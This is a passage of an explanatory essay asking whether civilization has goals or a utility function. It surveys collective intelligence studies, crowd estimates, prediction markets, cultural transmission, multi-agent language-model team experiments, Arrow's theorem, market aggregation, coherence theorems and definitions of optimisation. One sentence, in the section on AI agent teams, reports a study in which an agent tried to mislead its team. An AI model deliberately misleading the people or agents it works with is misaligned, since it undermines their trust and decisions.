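### Is there a general group ability?

People who do well at one kind of mental test tend to do well at others, which psychologists attribute to a general factor of intelligence. Woolley and colleagues (2010) looked for a similar factor in groups. In two studies, 699 people worked in groups of two to five on tasks such as visual puzzles, brainstorming and dividing scarce resources. Groups that did well at one task tended to do well at the rest, and a single factor accounted for more than 40 per cent of the variation in their scores. The factor also helped to predict how well groups did at a separate task, draughts against a computer in the first study and architectural design in the second.

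This "collective intelligence factor" was only weakly related to the average or highest intelligence among a group's members. Groups scored higher when their members shared speaking turns more equally and were better at reading emotions from photographs of people's eyes.

Credé and Howardson (2017) reanalysed data from this and later studies. They argued that the factor explained little of how groups did on many of the tasks, and that a few groups who made no effort could produce a similar pattern because they would do badly on every task. Bates and Gupta (2017) ran three new studies with 312 people and found that members' individual IQs accounted for about 80 per cent of the differences between groups, and that taking turns had no effect.

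Riedl and colleagues (2021), who include Woolley, produced the largest synthesis, combining 22 studies of 5,279 people in 1,356 groups. They found the collective intelligence factor again, and how members worked together predicted it better than their individual skill. With so many groups, the factor is unlikely to be a fluke, but the larger sample doesn't rule out the possibility that unmotivated groups produced it. Researchers still disagree about how much of the factor comes from the members' own intelligence.

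Either way, the factor compares groups with other groups, so a group with a high score might still be worse than its cleverest member at every task.

### Averages, searches and bets

In 1906 visitors to a livestock show in Plymouth bought tickets to guess what an ox would weigh once the butcher had dressed it. The statistician Francis Galton examined 787 of the tickets and found that the median guess was 1,207 pounds, nine pounds more than the true weight of 1,198.

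Crowds can do this because individual errors partly cancel. Suppose a jar holds 500 beans, and three people guess 440, 530 and 560. The best of them is wrong by 30, but their average is 510, which is wrong by only 10. More generally, if people's errors are independent, average out at zero and have a typical size of σ, the average of *n* guesses has a typical error of

σ/√n

A hundred people who are each typically out by 100 beans would together be out by about 10. But people often make the same mistake. If any two people's errors have a correlation of ρ, the typical error of the average is

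√(ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ²/n)

With a correlation of 0.25, the same hundred people's average would be off by about 51 beans, and adding more people could not bring the error below 50. If everyone had learned from the same wrong textbook, the average of eight billion answers would be little more accurate than one person's answer.

Averaging also fails when the task is to find something, since the average of two good routes down a mountain may go over a cliff. Hong and Page (2004) simulated searchers on a ring of 2,000 points, each with a random value of up to 100. Each searcher had three step lengths, such as 3, 7 and 10. It moved ahead by one of these steps if the value there was higher, and stopped when none of them would help. The next member of its team then started from that point. Teams of ten randomly chosen searchers reached an average value of about 94.5, while teams of the ten individually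 best searchers reached about 92.6. The best searchers tended to use similar steps, so they got stuck in the same places.

Hong and Page also proved a theorem with a similar conclusion, which others have used to argue that diversity matters more than ability. The mathematician Abigail Thompson (2014) objected that the theorem assumes nearly everything it concludes. It assumes that whenever one searcher is stuck short of the best solution, some other searcher can improve on it, so a large enough mixed team cannot fail. The team of "best" searchers consists of copies of a single searcher, who by assumption sometimes gets stuck. She also thought the simulation showed the value of randomness rather than diversity. Grim and colleagues (2019) later found that teams of the best searchers often won if nearby points had similar values, so that skill in one place carried over to another. The model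 therefore shows that a mixed team can beat a team of experts, but not how often this happens in real problems.

*Prediction markets* pool opinions by letting people bet. If a contract pays a dollar when a candidate wins, a price of 60 cents implies that she has about a 60 per cent chance. Berg, Nelson and Rietz (2008) compared the Iowa Electronic Markets with 964 polls from five American presidential elections, and the market was closer to the final result 74 per cent of the time. Erikson and Wlezien (2008) replied that a poll measures opinion on one day and isn't meant as a forecast. When they adjusted the polls for the fact that early leads usually shrink, the polls did better than the market.

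Atanasov and colleagues (2017) ran a more direct test with over 2,400 forecasters and 261 questions about world events. The market beat a simple average of people's forecasts but lost to an average that gave more weight to recent forecasts and to people with good records. Few organisations use prediction markets. Arbital suggests that companies avoid them because the predictions often embarrass overconfident managers.

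### Knowledge built up over generations

Most of civilization's knowledge came from earlier generations, and Henrich argues that the size of a population affects how much it can retain. His best-known example (2004) is Tasmania, which rising seas cut off from mainland Australia more than 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, its few thousand inhabitants had a much simpler set of tools than people on the mainland. They no longer made bone tools or caught fish, although their ancestors had done both.

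In Henrich's model, each learner tries to copy the most skilled person in the community. Most copies are worse than the original, but occasionally a learner does better, through luck or a helpful mistake. A larger community has more chances of this. The average change in skill from one generation to the next is

Δz = −α + β(0.577 + ln N)

Here α is how far copies tend to fall short, β is how much they vary, and N is the number of learners. If α is eight times β, skill improves in communities of more than about 1,700 learners and declines in smaller ones. Harder skills have a larger α, so a community that becomes isolated should lose those first.

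Read (2006) replied that Tasmanians may have had the tools they needed, and that the environment explains differences between hunter-gatherers' tools better than population does. Vaesen and colleagues (2016) argued that the archaeological record does not generally support the theory. They also doubted its assumptions, since children in many societies learn mainly from their parents rather than from the best craftsman available.

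Kline and Boyd (2010) found some support for Henrich in the fishing equipment of ten Pacific island societies. Hawaii had about 275,000 people and 71 types of tool, and Malekula had 1,100 people and 13 types. But the Trobriand Islands had 8,000 people and 19 types, while Yap had fewer than 5,000 people and 43 types. Population seems to matter, but ten societies are too few to separate its effect from those of other differences between the islands.

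Laboratory experiments can vary group size and nothing else. Derex and colleagues (2013) had 366 people design virtual arrowheads and fishing nets in groups of 2, 4, 8 or 16. Larger groups were more likely to improve their designs and less likely to lose the fishing net, the more complicated of the two. Muthukrishna and colleagues (2014) set up chains of ten generations in which people learned to recreate a picture with unfamiliar software. Each learner saw the work of either one or five people from the previous generation. By the last generation, the least skilled person with five teachers outperformed the most skilled person with one.

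An experiment with paper aeroplanes had the opposite result. Fay and colleagues (2019) had 543 people build planes after seeing those made by one, two or four predecessors. Flight distances improved only in the chains with one predecessor. The researchers suggest that people who saw more planes could not keep track of which features had worked. A larger population gives learners better examples to copy, but they still have to recognise which examples are better.

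### Voices inside one AI model

Evans and colleagues base part of their case for social intelligence on *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (Kim, Lai and colleagues, 2026), a study of a "group" inside a single machine. Kim, Lai and colleagues gave 8,262 problems to several language models and used another model as a judge to count how often each one's written reasoning contained questions followed by answers, changes of viewpoint or contradictions. Questions and changes of viewpoint were much more frequent in the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason before answering, than in that of DeepSeek-V3, an ordinary model with the same base, even after controlling for text length. They checked the judge on human debates with the speakers' names removed. It matched 82 per cent of the words to the right speaker in debates between two people, and 69 per cent in debates between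 four.

To test whether conversation helps, they took a small model derived from R1 and amplified an internal feature that is active on conversational expressions of surprise such as "Oh!". This raised the model's accuracy on 1,024 arithmetic puzzles from 27.1 to 54.8 per cent. One such puzzle is to make 32 from 25, 30, 3 and 4, which can be done with (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. In a separate experiment, small models first trained on dialogues learned to solve these puzzles faster than models first trained on monologues.

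Evans and his co-authors, two of whom worked on the study, say that conversational structure "causally accounts for" the advantage of reasoning models on hard tasks. Results from one small model playing an arithmetic game cannot support such a broad claim. Amplifying a randomly chosen conversational feature raised accuracy by only about four percentage points more than amplifying a non-conversational one, so most of the gain may be specific to the feature the study used.

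### Teams of AI agents

Teams of separate agents are closer to human groups. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared such teams with single agents given the same resources, using nine models, four kinds of team and six sets of tasks. On financial analysis, where one agent could examine company filings while another read the news, a team with a coordinator raised the average success rate from 34.9 to 63.1 per cent. On planning tasks in Minecraft, every kind of team did worse than a single agent, with success rates between 17 and 35 per cent compared with 56.8 per cent. Over all six sets, the average effect of using a team was close to zero.

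One of the Minecraft tasks was to make a stone wall. A single agent looked up the recipe, put the stones in place and made the wall. A team assigned the recipe to one agent, the inventory to a second and the crafting to a third, although the recipe took only a moment to look up and every agent could already see the inventory. The agents used up their budget on messages. The comparison puts teams at a disadvantage, because a firm that hires more people usually gets more hours of work, whereas these teams had to divide a fixed budget. Two of the six sets also used only 20 problems for each combination of model and team.

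*Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues, 2026) measured how fast teams of one to five agents completed programming projects with 20 parts. In the most parallel projects, 18 parts were independent, so by Amdahl's law five agents could finish at most 3.6 times as fast as one. In the most serial projects, 16 parts depended on one another, and five agents could finish at most 1.2 times as fast.

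Most teams did not reach these limits. When the researchers assigned the parts in advance, the median team was 1.36 times as fast as a single agent. When agents chose their own parts, the median team took longer than one agent working alone, because agents overwrote one another's files or started on parts that depended on unfinished work. On serial projects, assigned teams used almost six times as much text as a single agent but were only 1.13 times as fast. One advantage of letting agents choose their own parts was that faster agents could take over from slow ones.

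Neither study shows whether a team can recognise its best member. Pappu and colleagues tested this by having four different models discuss each question for four rounds and then vote. They used 100 questions from each of five tests. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Test | Team | Team told whom to trust | Best single model | At least one model right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU Pro (general knowledge) | 86 | 86 | 86.5 | 91.8 |
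| GPQA Diamond (graduate science) | 76 | 83 | 78 | 88.8 |
| SimpleQA (facts) | 51 | 60 | 52 | 62.3 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 28 | 36 | 29 | 47.5 |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 63 | 75 | 73.5 | 79 |

Pappu and colleagues say that teams fell short of their best member by 6.3 to 41.1 per cent, where "best member" means the score in the last column, which a team would get if it always went with whichever member was right. The team roughly matched the best single model on four tests and was clearly worse only at mathematics. When it was told which model to trust on each question, it beat the best single model on four of the five tests, but nobody could tell it that in practice without already knowing the answers.

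The teams did much worse when one member had nearly all the knowledge. In one exercise they ranked 15 items by their usefulness after a shipwreck. Even when they knew which agent had the coastguard's reasoning, their rankings contained 59 per cent more error than that agent's. The other agents kept proposing compromises, and on tasks like this teams of eight did worse than teams of two. Compromising also protected the teams from sabotage, because it diluted the advice of an agent that was trying to mislead them. These exercises used small, older models, and newer ones may defer to experts more readily.

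If a team's main benefit comes from combining skills, one agent with all those skills might do as well. *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail* (2026) reports that a single agent with a library of skills can come close to a team's performance using much less text, but does worse once the library contains too many easily confused skills. People reach a limit on their skills much sooner, because nobody has time to learn both surgery and bridge-building well. Human civilization therefore depends on teams more than a civilization of AI agents might.

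### Why none of this measures civilization

These studies cover puzzles, general-knowledge questions, estimates, forecasts, tool-making, computer work and a game of chess. Someone outside the group chose nearly all of the problems and usually had a way to score the answers. Civilization also has to decide which problems to work on, and it often has to act before anyone knows whether an answer is right.

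We cannot extrapolate from a small group to eight billion people, because larger groups do better in some cases and worse in others. Groups of 16 were better than pairs at preserving the design of a fishing net, but eight AI agents were worse than two at ranking survival equipment. Civilization contains both kinds of group, and nobody has worked out how much of its work resembles each.

A direct measurement would require something to compare civilization with. Laughlin could compare his groups with students working alone, but nobody can recruit people who grew up without a civilization or rerun history with half the population. Comparisons between isolated societies come closest, but researchers still disagree about the Tasmanian case after two decades.

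## Whether a market or a society has a utility function

Researchers set a standard for scoring the groups in these experiments, but nobody has set one for civilization. If civilization had a utility function, we could infer a standard from its choices, as we did with the café customer, and then ask how well it was doing. Economists have extensively studied whether groups of people have utility functions. Groups mostly don't, although this matters less than one might expect.

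### Three councillors and an empty plot

Suppose a council of three has to decide what to build on an empty plot.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Councillor 1 | Library | Pool | Car park |
| Councillor 2 | Pool | Car park | Library |
| Councillor 3 | Car park | Library | Pool |

Two of the three prefer the library to the pool, two prefer the pool to the car park, and two prefer the car park to the library. No scores for the three options can match these majorities, because the majorities form a cycle. The Marquis de Condorcet discovered this voting paradox in 1785.

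A council like this can waste money. Say it has approved the library. One majority would pay an architect £5,000 to change the plans to a car park, another would pay the same to change them to a pool, and a third would pay the same to go back to the library. The order of voting also matters. If the council votes on the library against the pool and then puts the winner against the car park, it gets a car park. If it begins with the pool against the car park, it gets a library. A chairman who knows how everyone will vote can get whichever project he likes by choosing the order.

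Perhaps a cleverer procedure would avoid the circle. Kenneth Arrow looked for one that takes everybody's rankings and produces a single ranking for society. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) lists the five conditions he wanted it to meet:

1. It works whatever rankings people happen to have.
2. It always produces a ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
3. If everyone prefers one option to another, society does too.
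4. There is no dictator, meaning a person whose preferences society adopts every time.
5. Society's ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two.

Arrow proved in 1951 that if there are more than two options, no procedure meets all five conditions. Majority voting fails because it can produce a cycle. Awarding points for first, second and third place avoids cycles, but then society's choice between the library and the pool can depend on where people rank the car park. The discursive dilemma is the corresponding problem for combining judgements rather than preferences.

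This result still allows a society to have a utility function in some cases. If the council only had to decide how much to spend on a library, and each councillor preferred sums closer to her own ideal, majority voting would produce a consistent ranking. Arrow also let the procedure use only people's rankings, not the strength of their preferences, because he thought it made no sense to add one person's utility to another's. Anyone who thinks it does make sense can add everyone's utilities together and call the total society's utility function, but someone has to do that addition, and a council doesn't do it by voting.

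Even then, the total may not rank the same options consistently over time. Suppose two neighbours want a playground. One values enjoyment next year at 90 per cent of the same enjoyment now, and the other at 50 per cent. If we give them equal weight, together they value next year's enjoyment at 70 per cent and that of the year after at 53 per cent (the average of 81 and 25). They can have a simple playground in one year, worth 10 to each of them, or a better one in two years, worth 14. Today they value the better one more, at 7.4 against 7 for the simple one. A year later, they could have the simple one at once, and they value it more, at 10 against 9.8. Their combined preference has reversed, even though the patient neighbour still prefers the better playground and the impatient one still prefers the simple one.

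The economists Matthew Jackson and Leeat Yariv proved in *Collective Dynamic Choice* that if the members of a group differ at all in their patience, any efficient way of combining their utilities without a dictator will be inconsistent over time. In Jackson and Yariv's laboratory experiments, three quarters of the people who chose on behalf of a group gave extra weight to the present, and fewer than 2 per cent chose consistently.

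### A village that wants more rice when the price triples

People in a market don't vote on what the market should do, so Arrow's theorem doesn't apply to it directly. We can still ask whether a market behaves like a single shopper with a utility function. Economists first worked out which buying patterns could come from an individual who maximises utility, and, according to *What a Difference a Sum (∑) Makes* (2012), they later asked the same about whole markets.

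Such an individual never buys basket X when she could have had basket Y for less, and then buys Y when she could have afforded X. A market of such individuals can do that. Suppose a village has two farmers. One has 60 kg of rice and always eats 3 kg of rice with each kilo of beans. The other has 60 kg of beans and always eats 3 kg of beans with each kilo of rice. Beans cost a dollar a kilo throughout. The table shows what the farmers want to eat at two prices for rice.

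| | Rice at $1 | Rice at $3 |
|---|---|---|
| Rice farmer | 45 kg rice, 15 kg beans | 54 kg rice, 18 kg beans |
| Bean farmer | 15 kg rice, 45 kg beans | 10 kg rice, 30 kg beans |
| Village | 60 kg rice, 60 kg beans | 64 kg rice, 48 kg beans |

The village buys more rice after the price has tripled. At the old prices, it buys the first basket for $120, although the second costs only $112. At the new prices, both baskets cost $240, and it buys the second. Each farmer chooses sensibly, but no utility function would lead a single shopper to make the two farmers' combined purchases.

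In the 1970s Hugo Sonnenschein, Rolf Mantel and Gérard Debreu proved that markets can behave much more strangely than this. Kirman (1992), in *Whom or What Does the Representative Individual Represent?*, explains their results in terms of *excess demand*, which is what people want to have at given prices minus what they already own. Three features of an individual's excess demand carry over to the market: small changes in prices cause small changes in demand, people as a whole cannot plan to spend more than they have, and doubling every price makes no difference. Debreu showed that nothing else need carry over, because any pattern of excess demand with these three features could be produced by some set of individually rational people.

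So assuming that everyone maximises utility puts almost no limits on how a market as a whole responds to prices. The market might have several equilibria, and it might not return to any of them after a disturbance. In the village, the farmers want 64 kg of rice at the higher price but only 60 kg exist, which would push the price even higher. Mantel showed that these problems can arise even if each person buys goods in the same proportions however rich they are, as both farmers do.

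Debreu's result covers only prices above some minimum, which can be as small as we like. *Walrasian equilibria are almost always finite in number* (2025) shows that the result does not extend in the obvious way to all positive prices. Kirman thought that behaviour at prices near zero made no material difference to the main point. A more practical limit is that the theorem lets us choose people's tastes and possessions to produce the pattern we want. It shows what a market could do, but in most real markets people buy less of something when its price rises.

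### When one shopper can stand in for everyone

The village behaved oddly because the higher price of rice made the rice farmer richer, and he is the one who likes rice. His share of the village's income rose from a half to three quarters.

The economist W. M. Gorman worked out in 1953 when this cannot happen. Suppose that person *i* has income *w* and that her demand for each good takes the form

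xᵢ = aᵢ(p) + b(p)·wᵢ

where p stands for the prices. The first term can differ from person to person, so one may need insulin and another may not. But b is the same for everyone, which means that an extra dollar has the same effect on what people buy whoever gets it. Total demand then depends only on prices and total income, and economists can replace the whole population with a single *representative consumer*. Real people don't fit this very well. A poor family will spend much of an extra hundred dollars on food, and a surgeon will hardly notice it.

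A group of people with different tastes can also act as if it had a single utility function, as long as the proportions in which each person buys goods don't depend on her income and her share of total income never changes. *The geometry of consumer preference aggregation* (2024) credits this result to Eisenberg. If a village authority equalised the two farmers' incomes, they would want 56 kg of rice and 72 kg of beans when rice cost $3. The village would then buy less rice when its price rose, as a sensible shopper would.

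In *The Non-Existence of Representative Agents*, Jackson and Yariv (2015) set a stricter requirement, that the representative agent's preferences be a weighted average of people's preferences over their own shares. They find that such an agent exists only if everyone's utility is linear in what they receive, so that a tenth slice of cake adds as much utility as the first.

Even where a representative consumer exists, it would be a mistake to treat her preferences as society's. Kirman describes an example by Michael Jerison with two people and two situations. The representative buys exactly what the two people buy together, but she prefers the first situation while both of them prefer the second.

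### A couple who can't agree on a cottage

In *Why Subagents?* (2019), the AI researcher John Wentworth argues that lacking a utility function needn't be irrational, even though the council's circle of votes makes it look that way. He considers a committee that makes changes only by unanimous consent.

Suppose Anna and Ben own a holiday cottage together and will exchange it for another only if both agree. Cottage A is by the sea, B is in the mountains, and A+ is A with a better kitchen. The table shows how much each owner values each cottage.

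| | Anna | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 3 |
| A+ | 3.5 | 1.5 |

If they own A, Anna refuses to exchange it for B, and if they own B, Ben refuses to exchange it for A. A utility function would therefore have to give A and B the same number. They would gladly exchange A for A+, so A+ needs a higher number than A, and therefore than B. But if they own B, Ben refuses to exchange it for A+, because he would drop from 3 to 1.5, so no utility function fits what they do.

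But nobody can make fools of them as the architect did of the council. Every exchange they accept leaves both of them better off, so they can never return to a cottage they gave up or end up with one that both like less.

Anna and Ben have no preference between A and B, and a better kitchen doesn't give them one. The philosopher Elliott Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, calls this a *preferential gap*. It differs from indifference, because someone who is indifferent will take any small improvement. Thornley gives the example of two pots of ten dollars each. Add a dollar to either pot, and you will prefer that one. But if you have to choose between a Fabergé egg and your long-lost wedding album, adding a dollar to the egg may not settle the matter. Preferences that contain such gaps are *incomplete*.

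Arrow's framework can accommodate groups like this if we keep his other conditions but let society treat A and B as tied, and B and A+ as tied, while preferring A+ to A. Allan Gibbard showed that every procedure this allows gives each member of some group a veto over what society prefers. In Wentworth's committee, everyone has that veto.

Wentworth thinks a financial market resembles the couple. Traders exchange things only when both sides expect to gain, so the market does not waste value, but its behaviour depends on how wealth is divided among them. At the same prices, the market will hold more bonds if cautious investors have done well lately than if bold ones have. The market also has no preference between one division of wealth and another, because the traders who would lose from a change never agree to it.

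This is a fair description of an idealised market. In a real market, only the parties to a trade can veto it. A town downstream of a polluting tannery has no say when the tannery sells leather to a shoe factory, so a society can be left worse off by trades that satisfy every buyer and seller.

### The weighted sum

A good reply to Wentworth comes from economics. In 1960 Takashi Negishi showed that a competitive equilibrium maximises a weighted sum of everyone's utilities. If that is right, the market has an objective, and we only need to find the weights.

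Suppose two people have incomes of 3 and 1 and identical logarithmic preferences, so that each further loaf of bread is worth less to them in proportion to how many they already have. The market gives the richer person three quarters of everything. If there are 40 loaves, she gets 30. Now imagine a planner who divides the loaves so as to maximise

v·ln(x) + (1 − v)·ln(40 − x)

where x is the richer person's share and v is the weight that the planner gives to her utility. The best choice is x = 40v, so the planner also gives her 30 loaves if v is three quarters. The same weight works for every other good. This market therefore maximises a sum in which the richer person counts for three quarters and the poorer one for a quarter.

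But if a government takes 1 from the richer person and gives it to the poorer one, each has 2. The weights are now a half each, and the market divides the bread equally. What the market "maximises" has changed, even though everyone's tastes are the same as before. (The change doesn't show in total demand, which stays the same because identical preferences of this kind meet Gorman's conditions.) A price change can also shift the weights without any government action. In the village, a rise in the price of rice moved the farmers' incomes from equal to a ratio of three to one.

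One can get any weights in this way. *Post-AGI Economies* (Perrier, 2026) restates a standard theorem that, under suitable conditions, any efficient outcome is the competitive equilibrium of some redistribution of what people own. An outcome is *efficient* if nobody could be made better off without making somebody else worse off. Saying that a market maximises a weighted sum therefore tells us only that its outcome is efficient and that rich people count for more, both of which we already knew. Kirman makes a similar point about economists who fit an imaginary consumer to an equilibrium. The consumer matches society at that equilibrium, but there is no reason to expect the match to hold after a change of policy.

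Someone might answer that a person's utility function can change too, for example after a religious conversion, and that a market's weights would stay the same if nothing disturbed them. The second claim would be true if people could insure against everything in advance. The two farmers could agree that whoever gained from a price change would compensate the other. Their shares would then stay fixed, and the village would keep one utility function.

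### Contracting towards a ranking

Wentworth now thinks his original argument overlooked contracts. Nate Soares, a researcher at MIRI, had argued that traders would make agreements until the market had a utility function. He published an account of their debate as *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets*. Wentworth and David Lorell worked out the argument in *Why Not Subagents?* (2023).

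Their example is about pizza toppings, but it works for cottages too. Suppose Anna and Ben are about to inherit a cottage. It is equally likely that they will get A and then be offered B for it, or get B and then be offered A+ for it. If they keep their vetoes, they will refuse either offer and end up with A or B, which is worth 2 to each of them on average. But they could sign a contract beforehand in which Anna promises to accept B in place of A, and Ben promises to accept A+ in place of B. They would then end up with B or A+, worth 2.25 to each on average.

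If one offer is more likely than the other, the contract could be unfair, but a coin flip can correct this. Suppose the second situation is twice as likely as the first. If the couple agree to accept A+ only when a coin lands heads, they are as likely to end up in the mountains as they would be without the contract. The contract's only effect is that they sometimes get A+ instead of A, and they both prefer A+.

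Under the first contract, the couple rank A+ above B and B above A, which is a complete ranking. Wentworth and Lorell argue that such a gain is available whenever two options differ in value and the group does not rank either of them against a third. The group therefore has a reason to keep making contracts until it has a utility function. Wentworth and Lorell challenge economists with the argument that if markets have no representative agent, someone should be able to make money by arranging the missing contracts for a fee.

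They admit that the argument is incomplete. Anna and Ben might disagree about which offers are likely or how to share the gain. These problems are much worse for a whole society. The contract works because the couple sign it before they know which cottage they will get, but most people already know whether they were born in Norway or Niger, and Norwegians have little reason to insure against being born in Niger. People who are not yet born cannot sign anything. Contracts also need someone to enforce them, and Canada's exit from the Kyoto Protocol suggests that such promises between states are unreliable. Firms and marriages can probably get much closer to a complete ranking than civilization can.

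### Are groups without a utility function bound to lose?

This dispute stems from a claim that has circulated among AI safety researchers for years. According to the claim, *coherence theorems* prove that anything that doesn't maximise expected utility will follow a strategy worse than another available to it. (Expected utility is the average utility of the possible results, weighted by their probabilities.) If so, competition should eventually replace incoherent firms, societies and machines with coherent ones.

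Thornley checked the theorems people cited and concluded that none shows this. The best known, by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, is that an agent's choices maximise expected utility if and only if its preferences meet four conditions. One of these is completeness, which rules out gaps in those preferences. The theorem doesn't establish whether an agent that breaks the conditions will lose anything. Some of the other theorems are about beliefs rather than preferences. The Complete Class Theorem does concern bad strategies, but it assumes that preferences are complete.

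There are separate arguments that gaps are harmful. Suppose Anna and Ben drop their vetoes and choose arbitrarily whenever they have no joint preference. They own A+, exchange it for B, and then exchange B for A, ending up with a worse kitchen and nothing in return. Thornley replies that they can avoid this by never choosing anything worse than an option they have already turned down. Having given up A+, they would refuse A. This rule never forces them to act against a preference, provided that their strict preferences are consistent and they know in advance what offers are coming.

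In a comment on *Why Not Subagents?*, Thornley objected that Wentworth and Lorell had considered only a "myopic veto rule", under which a group refuses any exchange that makes one member worse off for the moment. If Anna knows that somebody will offer A+ for B tomorrow, she can accept B today without ranking it above A. This is a good objection when people can foresee the offers. When they can't, as with the inherited cottage, they have to commit before they know who will have to give way. A couple who keep to such a commitment behave much as if they had a complete ranking, whether or not we call their preferences complete.

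Thornley seems right that no theorem shows that a group must acquire a utility function. There could still be some pressure on it to do so, as Grace (2021) argues in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*. The strength of that pressure on a society will depend on whether anyone who notices the waste from its inconsistent choices can stop it.

### The river's utility function

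We can also trivially give anything a utility function. We assign 1 to the history of the world in which the system does exactly what it actually does, and 0 to every other history. The system then gets the highest possible score. This works for Anna and Ben, for the council that keeps paying its architect, and for a river flowing to the sea.

Less extreme versions of this trick are common. Perrier notes that when no single ranking of outcomes explains an agent's choices, you can often construct one by including the context in the description of each outcome. Wentworth does this for a traveller who prefers New York to Boston if she has come from Washington, but Boston to New York if she has come from Philadelphia. Her preferences are consistent if "New York from Washington" and "New York from Philadelphia" count as different outcomes.

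So a market has no utility function that depends only on the total quantities of goods, but it may well have one that also depends on who owns what and how they came to own it. How useful that function is depends on what it predicts. The café customer's three numbers came from her choices among drinks, but they would also predict what she orders when the café has run out of tea. A function that assigns 1 to whatever happens can't predict anything in advance.

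For the same reason, we could find a utility function for civilization without showing that it wants anything, just as we can contrive one for the river.

### People don't seem to have one either

Individual people probably fail the test as well. In well-known experiments, students who had just been given a coffee mug asked for about twice as much money to sell it as other students would pay for one. At a price in between, those with mugs keep them and those without do not buy, so their choices depend on what they already have, as Anna's and Ben's do. Wentworth suggests that a person may be something like a committee of parts that want different things. According to Arbital, corporations do not meet the conditions of the coherence theorems, just as the people in them do not.

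Yet people plainly have goals. A woman who can't say how many hours with her children a promotion is worth can still try to catch the 8.15 train, and run when she is late. Governments eradicated smallpox without first agreeing on how much a case of smallpox mattered compared with a mile of railway. If lacking a utility function kept civilization from being an agent, it would keep people from being agents too.

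Without a utility function, we have no single measure of how well civilization is doing. If a policy makes rice farmers richer and bean farmers poorer, we can't appeal to civilization's preferences to decide whether it was an improvement, and anyone who says it was must choose how much weight to give each group. Some comparisons don't need weights, though. When the scientists competing for grants all spent longer on their applications and gained nothing by it, that was a mistake whichever of them we care about most.

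## How to tell a tendency from a goal

People have goals without having utility functions, and civilization might too, so we need another way to find out whether it aims at the outcomes it moves towards. Plants are a useful comparison because they reliably move towards things and biologists know a good deal about how they do it.

A seedling on a windowsill bends towards the glass. Proteins in its cells absorb blue light from one side, the hormone auxin collects on the shaded side, and the cells there lengthen faster, so the stem curves. Charles Darwin and his son Francis reported in 1880 that grass seedlings stayed almost upright when small caps kept light off their tips, even though light still reached the part that bends.

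Biologists call this response *phototropism*. It usually brings the leaves more light, but nothing in the stem represents getting more light as an outcome. A seedling with a red lamp on one side hardly bends, even though leaves can use red light to make food, because the proteins that start the bending scarcely respond to red.

"Tropism" has no settled technical meaning for societies, and applying it to civilization is only an analogy. On this analogy, the parts of civilization respond in a fixed way to a stimulus such as profit, and their responses give the whole its direction. The analogy is weakest where people notice where they are heading and change their responses.

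### Coming back after a disturbance

In *The ground of optimization*, Alex Flint (2020) defines optimisation without mentioning goals. He calls something an *optimising system* if it moves towards a small set of target configurations from anywhere in a larger set of starting points, the *basin of attraction*, and keeps doing so when something disturbs it on the way.

One of his examples is a program that finds the square root of two by improving a guess over and over. If somebody changes the current guess from 1.3 to 3 while the program is running, it still ends up at 1.414. Builders do something similar when they replace a wall that somebody removed overnight. But a satellite pushed out of its orbit has no tendency to go back.

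A ball rolling to the bottom of a valley also meets the definition, although a fence would stop it. A robot instructed to get the ball to the bottom can lift it over the fence. Flint therefore treats optimisation as a matter of degree, depending on how many kinds of disturbance a system can overcome. He also considers how easily someone could change a system's target. Altering a few memory cells could make the robot take the ball somewhere else, whereas to make a tree grow leaves of a different shape, you would have to alter the DNA in all its cells.

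The tree is perhaps the closest of these examples to civilization. It can grow a new trunk if you cut it off at the base, yet no part of it optimises the rest. Flint thinks people look for a central mind with intentions because they believe they have one themselves.

But his definition is broad. *Defining optimization* points out that most definitions of optimisation include very simple systems that settle into a stable state, although people are usually interested in optimisation because it is surprising or impressive. In *A Matter of Time*, López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026) object that a flame, a hurricane, a thermostat and a living cell can all show stable behaviour, but for different reasons. A person decides what temperature a thermostat should keep, whereas a cell maintains the conditions it needs to survive. They think that agency begins only when a system acts in light of possible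 futures. If they are right, a system's return to a stable state after a disturbance is evidence of a tendency, but not of a goal.

### Bottle caps and livers

One could instead compare the world with and without the system. If an outcome is much more common with it, perhaps the system is optimising for that outcome. *Bottle Caps Aren't Optimisers* (Filan, 2018) gives two counterexamples. A cap keeps water in a bottle, but it is only a rigid object that somebody designed for the purpose. Filan's liver raises his bank balance, since he could not earn anything without it, but it would be odd to say that his liver is trying to make him rich.

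Flint's definition excludes the bottle cap, because water that gets out has no tendency to go back in. For the liver, he says we should ask only whether the whole system, person and economy together, is optimising. This avoids the absurd conclusion but doesn't identify which part has the aim, which people often disagree about in the case of civilization.

The comparison can also miss steering that is really happening, as Filan argues in *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization*. Suppose a pilot is flying to Lisbon, and an autopilot will take over if she stops. The aircraft would reach Lisbon without her, but she is still steering it there.

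Arguments about civilization often infer goals from results. Californian almond growers would earn far less without honeybees, but that doesn't mean the bees aim to increase almond sales. Filan thinks a good definition of optimisation should refer to what happens inside a system, though in a later review of his post he said he knew of no definition that met his objections.

### Predicting with a goal

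The philosopher Daniel Dennett was less concerned with a system's internal workings. He held that we may treat a system as having beliefs and goals when doing so helps us predict it, and he called this the *intentional stance*. Someone playing against a chess program will do better by assuming it is trying to win than by studying its circuits. Filan objects that this approach fails for a person who has the program's code and can compute its next move. That person can predict the moves without assuming a goal, although the goal would still be a much shorter explanation of them than the code.

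MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turn Dennett's idea into a number. They imagine a mouse in the middle of a row of squares, with cheese at one end. Suppose it goes towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time. Someone who assumes that it wants the cheese but sometimes makes mistakes can give the right direction a probability of 0.8. Someone with no theory gives each direction 0.5. The mouse's score is the average advantage of the first prediction over the second, in logarithms:

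0.8 × ln(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.5) ≈ 0.19

A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, and one that wanders at random scores 0. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because you can predict its movements equally well from where the cheese is.

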